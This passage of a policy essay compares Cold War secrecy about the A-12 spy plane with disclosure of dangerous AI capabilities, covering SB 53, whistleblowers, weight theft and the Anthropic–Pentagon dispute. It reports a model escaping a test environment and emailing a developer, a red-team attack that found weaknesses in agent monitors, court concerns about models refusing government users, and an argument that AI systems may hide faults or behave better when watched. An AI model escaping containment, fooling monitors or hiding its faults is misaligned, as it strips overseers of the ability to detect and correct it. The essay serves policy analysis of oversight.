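| Subject of the report | A flaw in a product | A dangerous capability of a model, in any field | Software flaws, and models with strong cyber abilities |
| First to hear | The product's maker or a coordinator | A coordinator, then defenders | The clearinghouse for flaws, the NSA and other agencies for models |
| Duty to report | Usually none | Mandatory for some developers, voluntary for others | None |
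| When the public hears | After a patch or a deadline | After defenders have had time, with no fixed date | The order does not say |

Unlike a flaw, a capability can't be patched. The browser's maker can fix the dozens of flaws from April, but the model may find more in May. A developer that promised to disclose a capability once the problem was fixed might therefore never have to. A fixed deadline would be better. For example, the developer could promise to publish a plain description of what a model can do within 90 days of first telling an outsider, and withhold the details of any flaws that are still unpatched. O'Brien and colleagues listed the lack of reporting deadlines among the gaps they found, and the 2026 order does not close that gap.

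### Telling overseers first

In 1963 most members of Congress voted on rival aircraft without knowing that OXCART existed. Green and Long describe a modern version of the problem that occurs even in classified war games. One player called the secret weapons "magic pixie dust", and most players may not know what these weapons do and so be unable to plan around them.

Outside overseers can also find mistakes that insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. They want developers to disclose four kinds of information about models used for sensitive work inside the company: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their questions are quite specific:

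- How long do the models work without a person steering them?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has anyone tested whether the model can fool its monitors?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

The public would get summaries, while regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Developers would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

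The America First Policy Institute is more concerned with undisclosed models, which it estimates were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. It notes that Safe Superintelligence, a company led by a co-founder of OpenAI, has never released a model, so the government has no view of its work. The institute proposes applying the existing voluntary framework to undisclosed models, requiring companies to give officials access to them, or having companies report on them regularly, perhaps every month. The 1960s precedent best supports regular reports, because Allott needed to know that the A-12 existed and what it cost but did not need access to the plane itself.

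Telling an overseer in confidence can also silence them. Scoville wanted to brief the most likely critics in Congress partly to keep them quiet, and Cannon's five members could not warn colleagues who were about to vote. AI companies fear the opposite, that officials will leak their trade secrets. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is one reason companies hold information back.

Carnegie and Carson's findings on nuclear inspectors suggest that companies afraid to report would report more if their information were better protected. It is harder to keep overseers from being silenced. It would help to brief people with different duties, including some who answer to the public, and to set a date after which they may speak. The current American framework does neither in public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is still unclear who may see the framework and whether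 it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for defence, because a hospital in Manchester may run the same software as a bank in Chicago.

### What a partial disclosure gives away

Nine days after Johnson's announcement, Aviation Week ran the headline "A-11 Proven In Reconnaissance Missions". The magazine had recognized that the interceptor story was a cover, but no A-12 flew a mission for another three years. A partial disclosure makes readers look for the rest, and they may come to believe falsehoods as well as the facts the holder wanted to hide.

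Skilled readers can infer much of what a disclosure leaves out. Aviation Week sent an engineer to see the YF-12A that autumn and work out its mission and performance by eye. In 2026 METR inferred from OpenAI's loss record that progress had accelerated. Software patches have the same weakness, because an attacker can compare a program before and after the patch and often work out what the flaw was. Anyone who is slow to install the patch is then in more danger than before.

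Killian and Land took this as a reason to say nothing. However, the reporters of 1964 mostly worked out who had ordered the plane, which was embarrassing but did not help anyone shoot it down. The useful test is whether an expert could derive something from a disclosure that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by, for example, giving regulators the details first and publishing them after a short delay, or replacing exact figures for computing power with relative ones.

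A developer can easily avoid some of the confusion by giving each version of a model its own name and stating which version produced each result. This would have prevented the mix-up over Mythos Preview's scores.

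## Where the precedent fails for private AI companies

Everyone who argued over disclosing the A-12 either worked for the same government or advised it, and the president could settle the argument. A private AI company holds its own secret, has to answer to courts and investors for what it says, and competes with firms that may soon build something similar. The capability it keeps secret can also hurt people who have never heard of it. The premises drawn from the 1960s are all weaker for such a company, though each still applies in part.

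### Authority

Lockheed built the A-12 under contract for the CIA. Its designer, Kelly Johnson, could suggest a name for the president to use, but he had no say in whether the president made an announcement or where the CIA flew the plane. An AI company usually owns its models and sells access on terms it writes. The advice to tell overseers before the public assumes that the overseers have authority over the secret. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who decides what the military may do with Claude, a closely related question.

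According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense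 Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Two courts then reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that, within days, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government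 users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left the balancing of such risks to "the President and the Secretary of War".

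The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

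Judge Lin's order makes deliberate sabotage look unlikely. Anthropic had no access to the systems where the Pentagon ran Claude, and the refusals the government repeatedly cited came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial model. But her findings do not fully resolve the majority's worry about behaviour that a company trains into a model before delivering it. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had no such worry about the A-12 in 1967, because a plane could not refuse to photograph Hanoi.

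The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case that officials who answer to the president and the people should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

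The dispute was about the use of a model, not its disclosure, but it affects the risks of telling the government first. The government that receives a report of a dangerous capability is both a regulator and a customer that may want the capability for itself, and a federal judge has found that the administration retaliated against a supplier. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies may conclude that they should report as little as the law allows.

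The dispute also showed that no single party knew the whole secret. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and what the model could do, but could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon knew its own operations but saw the model as what Judge Neomi Rao called "a fundamental black box". President Johnson, by contrast, could have learned everything about the A-12, from its radar-absorbing parts to its last mission, by asking people who worked for him.

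The advice to tell overseers first can still work if the overseer has no use for the capability. Congress could authorize an inspectorate to receive reports and order disclosure, and keep it separate from the agencies that buy AI or use it in attacks. Someone would then be entitled to decide, as was the case for the officials of 1964 but not for the parties of 2026.

### Truthfulness

Scoville and McMillan wanted the government to control the timing of disclosure partly so that it could choose the cover story. President Johnson's announcement protected the A-12 by crediting its speed to another aircraft. An AI company could time its disclosure just as well, but it could not lawfully mislead investors in the same way.

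American securities law forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling shares. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead by leaving something out. It does not generally punish silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission that makes no actual statement misleading. Johnson's statement deceived mostly through half-truths. A chief executive who credited a product on sale with the results of a secret model would be taking a serious legal risk, especially at a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was when the appeals court ruled.

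The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

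How much the ban covers depends on what counts as catastrophic risk. Besides the law's threshold of deaths or damage, the harm must come from a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

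A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack on a browser is supervising it, so the harm would probably fall outside this definition. A company could then mislead the public about how much its model helps human hackers without breaking this part of the law, though it might break others.

Suppose, however, that the laboratory's testers in April saw the new model carry out a whole attack unaided, on a scale that could cause a billion dollars of damage. In June a reporter asks whether any of the company's models can do this. The possible answers have rough counterparts in 1964:

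| Answer in June | Counterpart in 1964 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not discuss unreleased models" | Detailed performance would stay classified | Allowed |
| "No, none of them can" | Several A-11s were at Edwards | Banned as false |
| "The model we sell cannot", which is true | The A-12's speed, credited to the "A-11" | Probably banned as misleading |
| "No", from an executive whom the testers had not told | The president may not have known where the planes were | Excused only if it was reasonable not to check |

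The good-faith exception gives executives some reason to avoid finding out what their testers know, but an executive who answers such a question without asking the testers would struggle to call that reasonable.

A ban on false statements can also encourage companies to say nothing. In the comments on the blog post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one person thought that companies already had every reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that a penalty for false statements could still strengthen that reason, but that it does more good than harm if the law also makes companies say something detailed. That seems right, but SB 53 leaves a gap because it requires no public report about a particular model that a company keeps for itself.

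Losing the cover story hurts a company less than it would have hurt the CIA, because a company can still withhold information openly. Even Scoville wanted as much truth as possible. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. In Pozen's terms, this turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because the public knows that something is being withheld. But a company that reveals part of a secret has no false explanation to offer when people guess at the rest, so it should be ready to confirm more than the government did.

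### Motive

An AI company may profit from exaggerating or hiding a danger. In 1964, an election and a budget fight gave officials their own motives, but the government was not trying to sell the A-12.

Frightening AI capabilities are also impressive. Forrest recounts that testers asked Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secure environment, and it got out and emailed one of its developers to say so. A regulator might see that as a warning, while a business looking for an AI system that can finish a difficult job alone might see it as a recommendation. Forrest describes Anthropic's statement that the model was too powerful to release as the first of its kind and a wake-up call for government and industry.

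Companies also have other reasons to stay silent. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the founder of the AI Futures Project, predicts that company leaders will hide their most powerful systems because they fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder to catch up. It adds that they may also privately fear being shut down.

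Companies have reasons both to boast about dangerous capabilities and to hide them, so an announcement may give outsiders very little information. Suppose that 30 percent of new frontier models have some dangerous capability, and that companies announce a danger for 80 percent of the dangerous models and, to boast, for 40 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, they announce 24 dangerous ones and 28 harmless ones, so an announcement raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 30 percent to 24/52, or about 46 percent. Now suppose that fear of regulation makes companies hide half of the dangers they would have announced. They then announce 12 dangerous models and 28 harmless ones, and the chance is 12/40, or 30 percent, the same as without an announcement.

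This undermines the idea that a holder should disclose once secrecy has lost its value, because a company considers its share price when judging that value. Outside testing solves much of this problem. If an independent tester correctly identifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones, a finding of danger raises the chance that the model is dangerous in the same example from 30 to about 79 percent, whatever the company wanted people to think. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also helps, since a company can violate it by exaggerating the risk as well as by denying it.

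### Who bears the risk

Secrecy about the A-12 put few outsiders in danger. Walter Ray and Jack Weeks, who died flying it, knew what they were flying, and the governments that lent airfields had at least some idea of the risk. People on the ground faced sonic booms and a small chance of falling wreckage. A hidden AI model could harm people anywhere who use the software it can attack, and they have not agreed to that risk. The extended waiting rule partly accounts for this with E, the harm to people who cannot prepare.

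Kokotajlo makes a further claim, that secrecy makes the model itself more dangerous. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. The argument runs as follows:

1. There is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030, and by default it will keep the system secret for some months.
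2. Its leaders will prolong the secrecy while they use the system to automate their research and build more powerful ones.
3. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the systems can be trusted, and a similarly tiny group of executives and White House officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. Some faults lead a system to prevent people from noticing and fixing them. Once systems are more capable than their makers and have wide permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic.
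5. The likely result is a superhuman system that does not share its makers' aims, run by people who believe that it does.
6. Even if the system is sound, a tiny group will hold unprecedented power.

The fourth step has no counterpart in aviation. Investigators could work out that ice had blocked the airspeed tube on Ken Collins's A-12. An AI model, unlike an aircraft part, might behave better when it is being watched, and a few loyal engineers working in secret would be poorly placed to detect that.

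Letting in outside researchers could make a hidden fault more likely to be found, even if each of them is less likely to find it than an insider. Suppose 30 insiders each have a 1 percent chance of spotting the fault, independently of one another. The chance that they all miss it is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. If 10,000 outsiders each have a 0.02 percent chance, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9998^10,000, or about 14 percent, and the chance that everybody misses it is about 10 percent. Real researchers are not independent, since they use many of the same tests, and they would all miss a fault that no existing test can detect. Still, adding people raises the chance that somebody notices a fault, just as it raises the chance that somebody leaks a secret.

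Kokotajlo used to oppose openness, fearing it would set off a race that would be won by whoever cut corners on safety. The essay now argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will probably find out whatever the American public knows. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its work from Congress but failed to keep it from Soviet spies. Kokotajlo also came to think that even well-meaning people would abuse so much power.

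The essay does not ask companies to publish their models for anyone to download. It proposes that they should:

- promise publicly not to train AGI in secret
- publish their best internal test scores once their systems pass a set level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in use inside the company
- publish a safety case, meaning a full argument for why the system is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without clearing their words first

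The main objection is that disclosure would speed up rivals. The comparison with Soviet spies covers a foreign state, but American companies probably spy on each other much less effectively. Test scores and access to a model could show rivals which research direction works, help them raise money, and let them train their own systems on the model's answers. Some of the 10,000 researchers might also misuse the model. A defender of openness can reply that no company would fall behind by publishing if every company had to. It would still be unclear whether outside scrutiny would improve safety more than a closer race would harm it by reducing safety spending.

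Nobody has measured either effect. The objection is strong against revealing training methods, weaker against monitored access, and weakest against publishing scores and safety cases. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, which suggests that at least one of Anthropic's rivals needed little encouragement to develop this capability. It therefore seems reasonable to require scores and safety cases first, and to test wider access with hundreds of researchers before admitting thousands.

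Telling a few overseers about a dangerous AI capability is not enough. Cannon's group of five could judge whether a spy plane was a waste of money, because that required only trustworthy figures and common sense, but it could not have checked an AI system for faults that the system conceals. The precedent of telling overseers before the public may still hold if the overseers include many independent scientists who are free to say what worries them.

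### Few traces outside the building

The A-12 was hard to hide because it was loud, flew over several states, and sometimes crashed. A company can use a model for research inside a data centre without any such public signs. Outsiders can tell from the electricity bill that computers are running, but not what they are doing. Mathematical proofs and accidental break-ins reveal some models, but a company that wants to hide a model does not have to publish the model's proofs.

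The number of people who know could also shrink. Kokotajlo notes that AGI would let research continue with fewer humans than earlier secret projects needed, such as Google's Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees objected to both in 2018, and the public heard about it. In the 1964 example, waiting made sense only while the monthly risk of exposure with 7,000 insiders stayed below about 3.2 percent. With 50 equally discreet people, the risk would be below about 0.02 percent, and the secret would have a more than 99 percent chance of lasting a year. The warning that widely shared secrets come out therefore gives a company that can keep its circle that small no reason to disclose sooner.

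In that case the public depends on employees who are willing to speak and auditors whom companies let in. SB 53 protects some employees. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the person who made a report each month what they are doing about it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

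The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At the laboratory with the browser attacks, a tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains the model and overhears the results may not. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but may not help if the company is doing something dangerous but legal. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

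No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists the bill as in a Senate committee, where one of the 23 members had sponsored it, and it had not advanced by June 2026. Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from going to the government. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the bill would replace a patchwork of state laws and statutes written for other industries, though the group wants some gaps closed.

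Auditors have even less to rely on. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and no duty to reduce a catastrophic risk that a company finds. The second criticism goes slightly too far, because a company must comply with its published framework and so must reduce a risk if the framework says it will, although the company writes that framework itself. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft for discussion in Congress, included sections on independent audits and on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

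These measures could restore some of the pressure that crashes and sightings put on the CIA. A company would have a reason to disclose a dangerous capability early if it knew that any of several hundred employees could safely report the capability and that an auditor would visit in the autumn.

### Copying

News of the A-12 would not have given a rival the means to build one, and stealing one would have given the rival only a single aircraft. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which can be copied as a file. A thief with that file and powerful enough computers can run the model without understanding how the developer made it. This weakens the premise that a developer can safely reveal a capability as long as it keeps the method secret.

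In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. The America First Policy Institute argues that the theft of an undisclosed model would be especially bad because the company would not have shared it with the American government or industry. The thief would then have a more capable model than anything they were using for defence.

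The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to secure computers than to keep capabilities secret. An announcement may tell spies which company to attack, but they can already guess, and a company that says nothing may still lose the weights. Under the waiting rule, a theft lowers the value of secrecy, because the adversary already has what the company was hiding, and raises the harm to those who cannot prepare. A company that suspects a theft should at least warn defenders quickly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, though they may redact details that would help a thief.

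Competitors can also match a capability without stealing anything. Forrest expects other developers to match Mythos soon, because in AI "someone may get there first, but others catch up". The CIA worried mainly about one adversary, which would have needed years to catch up, whereas an AI company has several well-funded rivals, and a single announcement can lead all of them to move staff and computers to the same problem. Unless they are already working on it, an announcement could spread the capability more than a leak about the A-12 would have spread Mach 3 flight.

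### If the government built it

A government AI project like the Manhattan Project or OXCART would be closer to the precedent in some ways. The president could decide what to disclose, employees would hold clearances, and the project would not need to impress investors. Officials might also protect the weights better than a company in a hurry would. But outsiders would find the model just as hard to observe as a private one, a thief could copy it just as completely, and the public would bear the same risk.

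The old habits of secrecy could also return. Kokotajlo says the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, and Cannon had to refuse them money before they showed him anything. He also expects a secretive company to bring in the White House to protect itself. A president who knew nothing about the project might listen to a whistleblower and stop it, but one who had approved it would be more likely to think "Traitor!" and could help discredit the accusation. That president would probably lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and would hesitate to invite outside experts because each one might leak.

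Some of the rules on truthfulness would also stop applying. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company could therefore come under official secrecy without the government taking it over. If a secret federal model broke into a hospital's network during a test, officials could blame a foreign hacker, much as they told reporters in 1967 that the wreck in Nevada was an SR-71. An engineer who knew the truth could lawfully share the classified details only with people cleared to hear them, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, so the hospital would keep looking for the wrong intruder.
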